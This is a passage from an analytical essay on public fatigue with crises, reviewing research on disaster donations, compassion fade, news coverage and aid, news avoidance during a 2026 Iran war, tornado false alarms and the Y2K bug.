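Giving did not decline steadily from one appeal to the next. The Pakistan appeal came less than seven months after the one for Haiti, yet the response over 20 weeks was at least as large. Giving was weakest for Syria, where a civil war caused the crisis, and recovered eight months later for the Philippines. Between appeals, donations to the aid charities kept returning to about the same level.

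Five appeals are too few to separate the effect of their order from differences between the disasters. The DEC also chooses when to appeal. Sarah Smith, one of the researchers, explained in the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022) that it appeals when a disaster is serious enough and likely to bring in donations. It might therefore never appeal for a disaster that a weary public would ignore, and the data would then understate the public's fatigue.

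Still, people have kept giving to the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which has raised £2.5 billion from 79 appeals over 61 years, according to its *Annual Report* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two years into the pandemic, the DEC raised £100 million for people affected by the war. But Ukraine was close to Britain and constantly in the news, so a distant famine might not have raised as much.

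Disasters may reduce political donations more than gifts to other charities. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues compared gifts to the American Red Cross with donations to political candidates in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* In the six weeks after a disaster abroad, gifts to the Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent and political donations fell by 18.8 percent. Six weeks is too short to tell whether some of the political donations were only delayed, though a delay can do as much harm as a loss to a campaign that needs the money before an election.

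### Does compassion fall as victims multiply?

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) argued in *Compassion Fade* that sympathy is greatest for a single person and begins to decline with the second. They paid Swedish students 70 kronor and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Students who saw a photograph and description of one poor child gave 24.5 kronor on average, while those who saw two gave 21.5. This difference would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. In another experiment, each student considered one, two and eight children, and average gifts fell from 24.9 to 23.4 to 21.3 kronor. Activity in the muscles used for smiling also fell, which the researchers took as a sign that people felt less pleasure in helping.

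The decline disappeared when the children seemed to belong together. Students asked how much they would hypothetically give offered 31.8 kronor for one child but only 20.0 for eight unrelated children. When the researchers showed the eight in one photograph and called them a family, the figure was 32.1. The number of children evidently doesn't fully explain the decline, since students offered more for the same number when they could think of them as a unit.

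Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed that people who expect a request to help many victims dampen their feelings to avoid being overwhelmed. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports their finding that only people who were relatively good at controlling their emotions felt more sympathy for one victim than for eight. Västfjäll and colleagues thought their own results fitted this account poorly, because students gave less when they felt less pleasure, and their distress didn't predict how much they gave.

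Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that a well-known earlier experiment had compared a story and picture of one child with a list of statistics about millions of people. Only the story explained how a gift would help. Hart's group tried to remove such differences in two experiments with 924 and 1,085 Americans. They found no significant difference in feelings, donations or support for government aid between appeals about one person and appeals about many. The donations were only promises to share a $50 prize if the participant won it, which may have made people generous in every group.

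The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) pooled 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people helped less, and intended to help less, when the group of victims was larger. They also expected less satisfaction from helping and thought it would make less difference, but the size of the group had no significant effect on their concern for the victims.

Outside the laboratory, bigger disasters generally attract more aid, as Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf note in *The donation response to natural disasters*. In the tornado data, the first death had a large effect on giving and each further death a smaller one. So giving rises less than proportionally with the number of victims, but people don't give less to a thousand victims than to one. Västfjäll and colleagues suggested that sudden disasters differ from their experiments because the news carries many stories about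 individual victims and people have more time to take in the scale of the suffering.

In the Swedish experiments, the students who considered one, two and eight children saw 24 requests in a row and gave more early in the session than later. They hadn't run out of money, because the researchers gave them a fresh 70 kronor for each set of eight requests and carried out only one of their choices. This looks like a small case of real fatigue from repetition, although 24 requests in one sitting are very different from a few disasters a year.

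### Does other news push disasters aside?

In 1998 a storm in India killed 250 people and affected 40,000. American television covered it, and the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released government aid. In May 1999 a similar storm killed 278 people and affected 40,000. The same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and the networks covered the shooting instead. The victims of the second storm received no American government aid.

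In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters that occurred between 1968 and 2002. The US government's disaster office sent relief to about 20 percent of them, and the evening news covered about 10 percent.

Comparing aid for disasters that were in the news with aid for those that weren't would give the wrong estimate of how coverage affects aid. A severe earthquake gets both coverage and aid because it is severe, and officials who have already decided to help may alert reporters. Eisensee and Strömberg needed what economists call an *instrument*, something that changed the amount of coverage but had no other connection with the decision to send aid. They used the Olympic Games, which fill a lot of airtime but don't affect how deadly a flood is.

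They also used a broader measure, "news pressure", based on how many minutes each evening's broadcast spent on its top three items. On the night of O. J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, those items took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour program, leaving little time for other news. They averaged news pressure over the 40 days after each disaster and adjusted for country, type of disaster, month and year, since storms and the Olympics are both seasonal. They checked that disasters during the Games or busy news periods were no more or less deadly than others.

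During the Olympics, a disaster's chance of appearing on the news fell by about 5 percentage points, and its chance of receiving relief fell by about 6. When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by about 4 points and the chance of relief by about 3. If relief fell only because coverage did, dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives the effect of coverage on the chance of relief. Using both the Olympics and the length of the top news items, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised that chance by nearly 70 percentage points, with a large margin of error.

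That figure applies only to borderline disasters, which would make the news on a slow news day but not a busy one. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 would have received aid whatever else was on television. Across all disasters, the average effect is probably no more than about 16 points.

In their model, a disaster that killed about 560 people in the busiest news period had the same chance of relief as one that killed 100 in the quietest. The chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the death toll and falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. News pressure rose from 4.42 minutes in the quietest period to 14.19 in the busiest, which lowers the chance of relief by 0.0078 × 9.77, or about 0.076. To offset that, the logarithm of the death toll must rise by 0.076 ÷ 0.0442, or about 1.72, which means multiplying the deaths by 5.6. During the Olympics,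 a disaster needed about three times as many deaths as on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

Officials might also have been too busy with the Simpson trial or the Olympics to think about foreign floods, in which case news coverage was not the only cause. The estimated effect of coverage based on the Olympics alone was 110 percentage points, which is impossible and must reflect either chance or some other influence of the Games. But the effect of the Olympics on relief was just as strong without the four most political Games, and the effect of coverage was similar when the researchers dropped the busiest third of news periods. It also seems unlikely that an official would declare a disaster simply because there was little other news.

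Editors did not seem to tire of disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to be covered if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Three days is too short to rule out fatigue over a year of earthquakes, but the finding is evidence against the idea that editors want only one disaster at a time. Disasters competed for coverage with big news of any kind, including sport.

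### Dangers that have not yet struck

The claim about crowded news has the best support, as long as the competing news can be something other than a disaster. That evidence concerns government relief rather than private gifts, but the British donors' giving also seemed to depend on publicity. Scharf and colleagues found that donations rose significantly only when the appeal began, not when the disaster struck. The evidence mostly contradicts the idea that people give less because they have given before, at least for committed donors over a few months. Compassion may fade somewhat as the number of victims grows, but not enough to stop large disasters from attracting more money than small ones.

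Steady giving after disasters doesn't show that people will keep responding to warnings about a danger that has not yet struck. Each earthquake has new victims, but repeated warnings about the same possible catastrophe may sound much alike. Disaster donations also pay for help that people can use now, whereas someone who pays to prevent a catastrophe may never know whether the money made a difference.

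Distant dangers are also at a disadvantage in the news. The American networks covered about 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Food shortages have victims to film, so a danger that hasn't killed anyone could struggle even more to get on the news, including in a quiet week. Its absence would be little evidence that viewers were tired of it.

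People can also donate large sums after a disaster whose risk they had neglected. Americans gave more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, but the storm's economic cost was more than $250 billion. Västfjäll and colleagues thought that people feel the same numbness toward preventing the next disaster as they had shown in the experiments. The researchers didn't test this, and the donation studies can't settle it because they measured only what people gave after disasters.

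## News avoidance and the 2026 Iran war

Many people say they avoid the news, and more say so than a decade ago. This is often taken as a sign that a long run of crises has worn the public out. The surveys behind this claim record what people say about their habits. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 makes it possible to compare those answers with what people did when another crisis arrived.

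### How many people avoid the news

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveys about 2,000 people a year in each of 48 countries and territories, and asks whether they find themselves "actively trying to avoid news these days". In 2017, 29 percent said they did so sometimes or often. *Digital News Report 2025* put the figure at 40 percent, the same as in 2024 and the highest until then. The 2026 report put it at 42 percent, which the institute considered essentially unchanged. Part of the long-term rise may be due to countries that joined the survey after 2017.

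In 2025, news avoidance ranged from 63 percent in Bulgaria to 11 percent in Japan. People in both countries hear about climate change and many of the same wars, so world events can't fully explain the difference. National politics and the quality of the local press presumably matter a great deal too.

A crisis close to home may raise news avoidance quickly. In early 2026 avoidance rose by 7 percentage points in Denmark and 9 in Norway, two of the largest increases anywhere. The Reuters Institute was interviewing people as a dispute over the future of Greenland, a Danish territory, was escalating, and it thinks the dispute probably contributed. But the Norwegian press was also covering two scandals involving the crown princess, so some Norwegians may have avoided the news because they were tired of reading about the royal family.

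In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), its director, Mitali Mukherjee, described news avoidance as an attitude as much as a behavior. Someone who checks the headlines ten times a day and wishes they didn't could truthfully answer that they often try to avoid the news, so the answer does not measure how much news a person reads.

The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has also fallen, from 59 percent in 2021 to just under 46 percent in 2026 across 46 countries and territories. The 2021 figure comes from the pandemic, when people had unusually good reasons to follow the news, but interest had been falling before that in some groups. The Reuters Institute's *People are turning away from the news* reports that between 2015 and 2024 interest fell by 22 points among people aged 18 to 24 and by 19 points among people without a university degree. One possible reason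 is that these groups have more entertaining things to look at on their phones, which would reduce their interest in news even in a peaceful decade.

### Who avoids it, and why

The Reuters Institute distinguishes two kinds of news avoiders. *Consistent avoiders* tend to have little interest in news and less education. *Selective avoiders* struggle with the amount of news and protect themselves by avoiding it at certain times or on certain topics. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for selective avoidance, but consistent avoiders may never have been interested enough in news to become fatigued by it.

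Young people are about as likely to avoid news as everyone else, with 42 percent doing so sometimes or often, according to Reuters Institute figures. They are more likely than older people to say that they feel powerless over problems such as climate change and economic insecurity, or that the news has little to do with their lives.

In 2025 the institute asked all respondents who avoided news at least occasionally, about 71 percent of the full sample, to choose their reasons from a list.

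| Reason for avoiding news | Share of avoiders | Approximate share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| It has a negative effect on my mood | 39% | 28% |
| The amount of news wears me out | 31% | 22% |
| There is too much coverage of war and conflict | 30% | 21% |
| There is too much coverage of politics | 29% | 20% |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20% | 14% |

Of these reasons for avoiding news, being worn out by the amount of it is the closest to catastrophe fatigue, because it depends on how much news there has been. But a person with this complaint might be just as tired of celebrity gossip, and a shorter daily summary could help. Distress is different because one horrible story can cause it on an otherwise quiet day. People who feel they can't do anything with the news resemble the Americans of the 1980s who expected a nuclear war and carried on as usual. They might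 return to the news if someone gave them something useful to do.

The reasons overlap. News avoiders could choose as many as they liked, and they picked about two each on average. A British woman of 51 told the institute that there were "multiple, enormous and overwhelming horrific situations left, right and centre", a complaint about both the number of crises and how upsetting they are. People also may not know why they avoid the news, or may say it is bad for their mood because that sounds better than preferring to watch football.

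### Does too much news cause avoidance?

According to the theory of *information overload*, people can process only so much at once, and beyond some point more news tires them and they start to shut it out. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In 2022, *Impact of Social Media News Overload on Social Media News Avoidance* described research on the link as "in its infancy".

Wu-Ouyang, Lu and Chen (2025), in *News avoidance or curation*, surveyed 834 people twice about how they used Facebook. People who used more news tended to have a greater fear of missing out, which was associated with feeling more overloaded. Overload in turn predicted that people would avoid news or curate it by adjusting what they saw. The analysis accounted for people's earlier answers, so it showed more than that overloaded people also tend to avoid news.

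Even so, two surveys can't establish the order of four steps, because some of the steps have to be measured at the same time. The indirect effect also didn't hold in every case. If the account is right, people who follow the news most eagerly are most at risk of overload, and some of them respond by becoming more selective about news rather than giving it up.

Difficulty judging what is true may contribute to news avoidance as much as the amount of news does. The Center for Political Studies' *More feelings of misinformation, more news avoidance, U-M study shows* (2024) describes a University of Michigan study, led by Ariel Hasell, that surveyed a panel of Americans three times. People who found it harder to tell fact from fiction were more likely to feel tired of news and to avoid it. They might accept the same amount of news if they trusted it more.

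Neither panel can rule out that something else, such as a stressful year, made people feel both overloaded and inclined to avoid the news. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people to receive many more news alerts than others for several months, then recording how much news each group chose to read. Overload is a reasonable explanation for some avoidance, but without that kind of evidence nobody can say how much.

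### Do avoiders know less or do less?

The best-known worry about news avoidance is that it produces uninformed citizens who don't vote. *Efficient Choice, Inefficient Democracy*, written in 2001, found some support for this. Among Americans who preferred entertainment to news, those with cable television or internet access knew less about politics and were less likely to vote than those without. When there were only a few channels, people who preferred entertainment often watched the evening news because nothing else was on.

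These people left the news because they had found something they liked better, not because they were tired of crises. Some researchers call this unintentional avoidance. The finding shows that losing contact with the news can have harmful political effects, but it can't show that selective avoidance has them too. A person who no longer reads about Gaza after dinner may know nearly as much about it as before, and have more energy to go to a meeting.

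Afromedia Network's *News Avoidance, News Fatigue* (2026) describes a study, presented at a conference in 2026, in which researchers interpreted avoidance as a way of setting boundaries rather than as apathy. Participants described avoiding news completely, temporarily, or only on certain topics or platforms. But people have an incentive to describe their own avoidance as healthy, so their accounts need checking against what they know and do.

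Selective news avoidance probably reduces awareness of slow dangers more than of sudden ones. Someone who checks the headlines once a day will still learn that a war has started, but could easily miss a gradual increase in the risk of one, which may never be the main story.

### The war on Bluesky

By February 2026, the war in Ukraine had lasted four years and people had been arguing about Gaza for more than two. If the public was worn out by then, people should have responded weakly to another war. If their attention was merely limited, they should have responded strongly but spent less time on other subjects.

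Kalashi and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland, studied 91.0 million English-language Bluesky posts and 645.5 million reposts of them. The data covered four three-month periods from September 2025 to late August 2026, and the war began at the start of the third. A language model sorted the posts into five categories: the war involving Iran, the war involving Israel and Palestine, the war involving Ukraine, other politics, and everything else. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that about 97 percent of all the labels were right, but that only 87 percent of the posts labeled as being about Iran were labeled correctly.

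Kalashi and colleagues used *reallocation* to mean that people already reposting about one of the three conflicts changed how they divided their reposts among them. *Activation* meant that someone went from fewer than three such reposts in one period to enough in the next to be classified by the conflicts they followed. *Contraction* meant that someone who had been following the conflicts dropped below three reposts. Fatigue should show up mainly as contraction.

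The war brought in many previously inactive people, while the researchers describe only some contraction. The number of people who mainly reposted about Iran grew more than tenfold. Nearly half of those who had focused on Ukraine switched directly to Iran. People who had focused on Israel and Palestine were less likely to switch, and more often kept their old focus or combined it with Iran.

The switch from Ukraine was less drastic than it sounds. Kalashi and colleagues counted people as focused on a conflict if it made up at least 60 percent of their reposts about the three conflicts. Suppose someone reposts seven posts about Ukraine in the winter and none about the other two conflicts. In the spring they repost seven about Ukraine and 28 about Iran. They now count as focused on Iran, which makes up 80 percent of their conflict reposts, although they repost as much about Ukraine as before.

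The shares of all reposts suggest that much of the change was of this kind. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for 83,866 people who had shown interest in Ukraine before the Iran war and were active in all four periods.

| Subject | When the war began | In the next three months |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, the United States and Israel | +6.32 | −4.61 |
| Israel and Palestine | +0.77 | −0.31 |
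| Ukraine | −0.89 | +0.30 |
| Other politics | −7.95 | +0.29 |
| Not political | +1.75 | +4.33 |

The share of posts about Ukraine fell by less than one point, while the share about other politics fell by almost eight. So for the typical person in this group, the Iran war displaced posts about elections, courts and domestic policy much more than posts about the war in Ukraine.

The rise in attention to Israel and Palestine was closely linked to the new war. Among 986,288 people who were active before and after the war began, each additional repost about Israel and Palestine was associated with about 2.2 additional reposts about Iran, after adjusting for changes in the other categories. Israel is a party to both conflicts, so people following one will keep coming across the other. Kalashi and colleagues only suggest that this connection matters, because they had just one closely related conflict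 and one more distant one to compare.

The war wasn't much of a disruption for most people on Bluesky. Only 43 percent of people had a bigger change in their mix of subjects when the war began than between the two earlier periods, compared with 86 percent of those interested in Ukraine and 78 percent of those interested in Israel and Palestine. The groups that changed most were also the most likely to move back. By the summer, 73 percent of the Ukraine group were closer to their pre-war mix than they had been in the spring.

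Among all the accounts active throughout, posts about Iran then lost about four-fifths of the share they had gained. The share of posts about other politics fell by another half a percentage point, while the share unrelated to politics grew.

That is the closest the study comes to showing fatigue, because we would expect it if people followed a war intensely for three months and then wanted a break. But the last period ran from the end of May to the end of August, when many people are on vacation and politics is often quiet. Non-political posts were also becoming more common on Bluesky before the war. Separating these explanations would require data from an ordinary summer.

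The study could also have missed some fatigue. The shares in the table cover only accounts that stayed active throughout, so they leave out anyone who became so sick of the news that they stopped using Bluesky. Reposts don't show what people read without reposting, and three-month periods can hide a burst of interest that lasted a week. Bluesky's users are also not typical of the public, and many of the consistent avoiders the Reuters Institute describes probably don't repost about foreign policy on any platform.

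The study also cannot show whether the war took attention away from AI, because AI had no separate category. A post about a proposed AI law would have counted as other politics, and one about a new chatbot as not political. The share of other politics fell overall, but posts about AI could have increased within that category.

### How long the war led voters' concerns

The war was the top issue in American polls only briefly. Napolitan News Service, a polling outlet run by Scott Rasmussen, regularly asks 2,000 registered voters to name the most important issue in their own words. Its *In Their Own Words* (2026) reported that the war had led for several weeks, but that by 20–23 April the economy was back in first place with 29 percent of answers, compared with 25 percent for Iran, foreign policy and war combined. The result a week later was almost the same, 28 percent to 24. The war had begun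 on 28 February, so it can't have led for much more than seven weeks.

Whether the war ranked first depends on how the pollster groups the answers. Only 12 percent named Iran itself in the first of these polls. Another 10 percent gave answers about foreign policy, some of which may have concerned Ukraine or China, and 3 percent said war. When Napolitan gave voters a list of issues to choose from, they usually put economic issues first. AI was not among the leading answers Napolitan published in either week.

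The war's fall from first place is also a poor measure of fatigue. A quarter of voters still named the war or foreign policy in late April, a large share for subjects that most Americans rarely mention. The war was also disrupting energy supplies, so voters upset about gasoline prices might have answered "the economy" because of the war. The ranking differed by party as well, with Republicans still putting the war slightly ahead of the economy on 20–23 April, by 32 percent to 30, while Democrats already put the economy first.

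### Worry across many issues at once

If crises wear people out in general, they should gradually worry less about most things. Gallup comes close to testing this every March, when it asks Americans how much they worry about domestic problems such as healthcare, crime and the environment, and averages the shares who worry "a great deal". According to Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026), the average across 16 issues fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 43 percent in 2026. That was the lowest average since March 2020, when it reached 38 percent, the lowest since the series began in 2001.

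Both low points came just as a major crisis was beginning, which looks like good evidence for a finite pool of worry. In 2026, worry fell for five of the 16 issues, including the economy and crime, and did not rise significantly for any. Worry about energy held steady even while the war was disrupting the world's energy supply.

The party figures suggest a different cause. Republicans' average worry fell from 42 to 30 percent between 2025 and 2026, while Democrats' barely moved, from 52 to 51. If about three in ten Americans are Republicans, a 12-point drop among them would lower the national average by 3.6 points, more than the entire decline. If fatigue from the war or from a decade of bad news were the cause, worry would probably have fallen noticeably among Democrats too.

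Republicans had become less worried because their party was in power. Their average had been 53 percent in Joe Biden's last year as president, when Democrats' was 37 percent. Gallup also finds in its older data that supporters of the president's party worry less and their opponents worry more. This pattern helps explain the record low of 2020, in Donald Trump's first term, when Republicans' average was even lower than in 2026.

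The timing makes the 2026 figure even weaker evidence about the war. The survey ended on 18 March, less than three weeks after the fighting started, according to InvestmentNews' *What’s the #1 domestic concern for Americans right now*. Gallup warns that the war escalated afterwards and that its figures may not reflect how people felt by the time it published them. The list also covered only domestic problems, so someone who was very worried about the war could have appeared unusually calm in the average.

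## False alarms: tornado warnings and the Year 2000 bug

Unlike news of a war, a warning describes something that may never happen, so false alarms could give people an extra reason to stop listening. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this false-alarm, or "cry wolf", effect because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed each one.

### The false-alarm ratio

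The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event followed:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits)

A hit is a warning followed by a tornado in the right place and period. If a county gets 20 tornado warnings in five years and a tornado follows five of them, the other 15 are false alarms, and the false alarm ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 percent. The actual national ratio was 74 percent between 2009 and early 2014, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

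Now suppose two more tornadoes hit the county without any warning. They don't change the false-alarm ratio, but they lower the *probability of detection*, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about, to 5 ÷ 7, or 71 percent. Forecasters could cut false alarms by waiting until they were surer. If they issued only 10 warnings and four were hits, the false-alarm ratio would fall to 60 percent, but they would have caught only four of the seven tornadoes, or 57 percent. Real forecasters have made this trade. Both figures have fallen across the United States since 2012, as Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) note in *Cry Wolf Effect?*

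False alarms take up people's time even if nobody loses trust in the warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004.

### Do people ignore warnings where false alarms are common?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, adjusting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The effect was about as large as that of earlier notice. They concluded that the Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false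 alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

This is a big effect, but casualties are indirect evidence. Nobody observed whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it, and areas with many false alarms could be deadlier for some reason the researchers couldn't adjust for.

Trainor and colleagues conducted 804 telephone interviews about what people had done during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, calling households in one affected county within about a month of each event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. A ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 18 percent lower odds of acting. If 60 percent of people act in a county with a ratio of 70 percent, for example, about 55 percent would act in a similar county with a ratio of 80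 percent. The same 10-point difference was associated with 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states and matched each person's answers to their county's record of tornado warnings over the previous five years. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning.

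Sampling error is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Given the margins of error, Lim and colleagues' results are consistent with the odds of acting falling by at most about 3 percent for each 10 points in one pair of surveys and about 6 percent in the other, both well short of 18 percent. The way the researchers measured things is a more likely explanation.

The telephone survey measured behavior better, because people were describing what they had done a few weeks earlier. In the online surveys, people described a past tornado that some may have remembered poorly. But the telephone survey covered only 17 events, so it had few counties to compare, and the analysis did not adjust for how dangerous each storm looked. In two of the events, no tornado came. Those counties' false-alarm ratios included the year of the event, so the same false alarm could have raised the ratio and given people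 less reason to shelter. Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to reach took part.

The online surveys covered far more counties, but their false-alarm ratios were an unreliable measure of what residents had experienced. The average participant's county had received about 13 warnings in five years, so one extra tornado could change the ratio by eight percentage points. About 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm, which left less variation to study.

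### Actual and perceived false alarms

People in both studies thought false alarms were much rarer than they were. Lim and colleagues' participants estimated on average that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, when the actual figure was about 87 percent, and people in counties with more false alarms did not give higher estimates. In the telephone survey, 65 percent of people rated how often false alarms happened in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time").

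One reason is that nobody tells the public when a warning was false. Another is that people define "false alarm" differently from forecasters. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what the term meant, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause, and 7 percent described siren tests and malfunctions. A family that hears a siren and then sees hail and a funnel cloud may feel the warning served them well, but the forecaster has to record a false alarm if the funnel never touches the ground.

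It is therefore puzzling that the actual ratio predicted behavior in the telephone survey while the perceived ratio did not. People who have taken shelter for several false alarms might respond more slowly to the next warning even if they can't estimate the ratio. The actual ratio might instead have been correlated with some other difference among a few counties that affected behavior. The interviews don't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

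In the online surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to act. This may be because people who often take shelter have more chances to find out that they didn't need to. Lim and colleagues also cite a study of students in Nebraska that found the opposite. According to their summary, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that perceived false alarms and perceived missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the Weather Service and people's intention to respond next time. So forecasters who cut false alarms by missing more tornadoes may gain little trust.

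In the online surveys, 58 percent of respondents said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess the next one. Relief and gratitude were the emotions that rose most when a warning turned out to be false. But people may not act as they say they will. In Carnation, Washington, an evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". Carnation is probably close to the worst case, because a siren that malfunctions does more damage to trust than a forecaster who misjudges a real storm.

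### An experiment with icy roads

Unlike a survey, an experiment lets researchers assign some people to receive more false alarms than others. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above 20 percent, since 0.20 × $5,000 = $1,000.

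Most players got advice from a computer aid. The researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the aid recommended salt, which changed the number of false alarms. Every version had 18 freezing nights. The table's figures come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which first described the experiment.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
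|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Players trusted the forecasts least, and made the most expensive decisions, when the aid gave the most false alarms. They followed its advice most closely at the two middle settings. When the aid gave the fewest false alarms, it also missed most of the freezing nights, and its advice barely affected their decisions. Reducing the false-alarm ratio from 64 to 60 percent made no significant difference.

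LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Even that may overstate their effect. The aid with the most false alarms also gave bad advice, because it told players to spend $1,000 when the expected penalty was sometimes only $500. Players may have ignored it for the sensible reason that following it wasted money.

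Telling players the chance of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. When the aid advised salting the road at a 20 percent chance of freezing, players who also saw the probability followed the advice more and made better decisions. Their trust was also higher, although that difference could have been due to chance. If the road doesn't freeze, a flat instruction to salt it looks wrong, but a warning of a 30 percent chance hasn't obviously failed.

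A later experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, reached a similar result. Recommendations to act, given alone, were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities, and forecasts that gave both kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining the reasoning behind a recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

Lost trust may also be hard to win back. In another of LeClerc's experiments, players who started with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved. The experiment was a single session in a computer lab, so the result may not apply to people who have years to change their minds. In its summary of the wider evidence, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that a high false-alarm ratio makes warnings less effective over time, and that openness from agencies can help keep people's trust.

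### The Year 2000 bug

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits, such as "60" for 1960. They expected people to replace the programs long before 2000, but many were still running in the 1990s. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Nobody knew how many programs would fail, or how badly. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the bug, known as Y2K, a "worldwide collective crisis" in its report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

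Governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $500 billion preparing for the Year 2000 bug, according to estimates in Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* Only minor problems occurred on 1 January 2000.

Many of the people who had organized the repairs credited this to their work. Bruce McConnell, who directed an international center for coordinating the effort, said the bug would have "significantly disrupted everyday life" if no one had fixed it (USInfo, 2000). Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional hearing on the subject, argued that private companies had spent heavily too, and that their boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars (*U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, Computerworld, 2000). Both men had reason to defend the spending. Horn's argument also assumes that company boards knew how large the danger was, though they were hearing the same warnings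 as everyone else.

The main argument against them is that countries that had done much less were fine. In September 1999 the Senate committee worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Governments told travelers to avoid some of these places and brought embassy staff home. The breakdowns didn't happen, and the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, called the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

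The economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted or misdirected. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) blamed technological and institutional factors for the overreaction. He thought most organizations should have waited and fixed problems as they appeared, and his *Y2K* points out that evidence for this existed before the date arrived. The consulting firm Gartner had suggested that about 30 percent of failures would happen before 2000, because computers were already making calculations about later years. If so, an unprepared business that had three small problems in 1999 could expect about seven more, which it could probably deal with as they came. No serious incidents occurred anywhere in 1999.

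Defenders of the repairs have several answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out that Russia and many poorer countries depended less on computers and that people there were more used to coping when things broke. It also questioned whether Italy and Spain had done so little. Some countries benefited from other people's work. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy, according to a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute as *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Some failures may also have gone unreported. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to mention theirs (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

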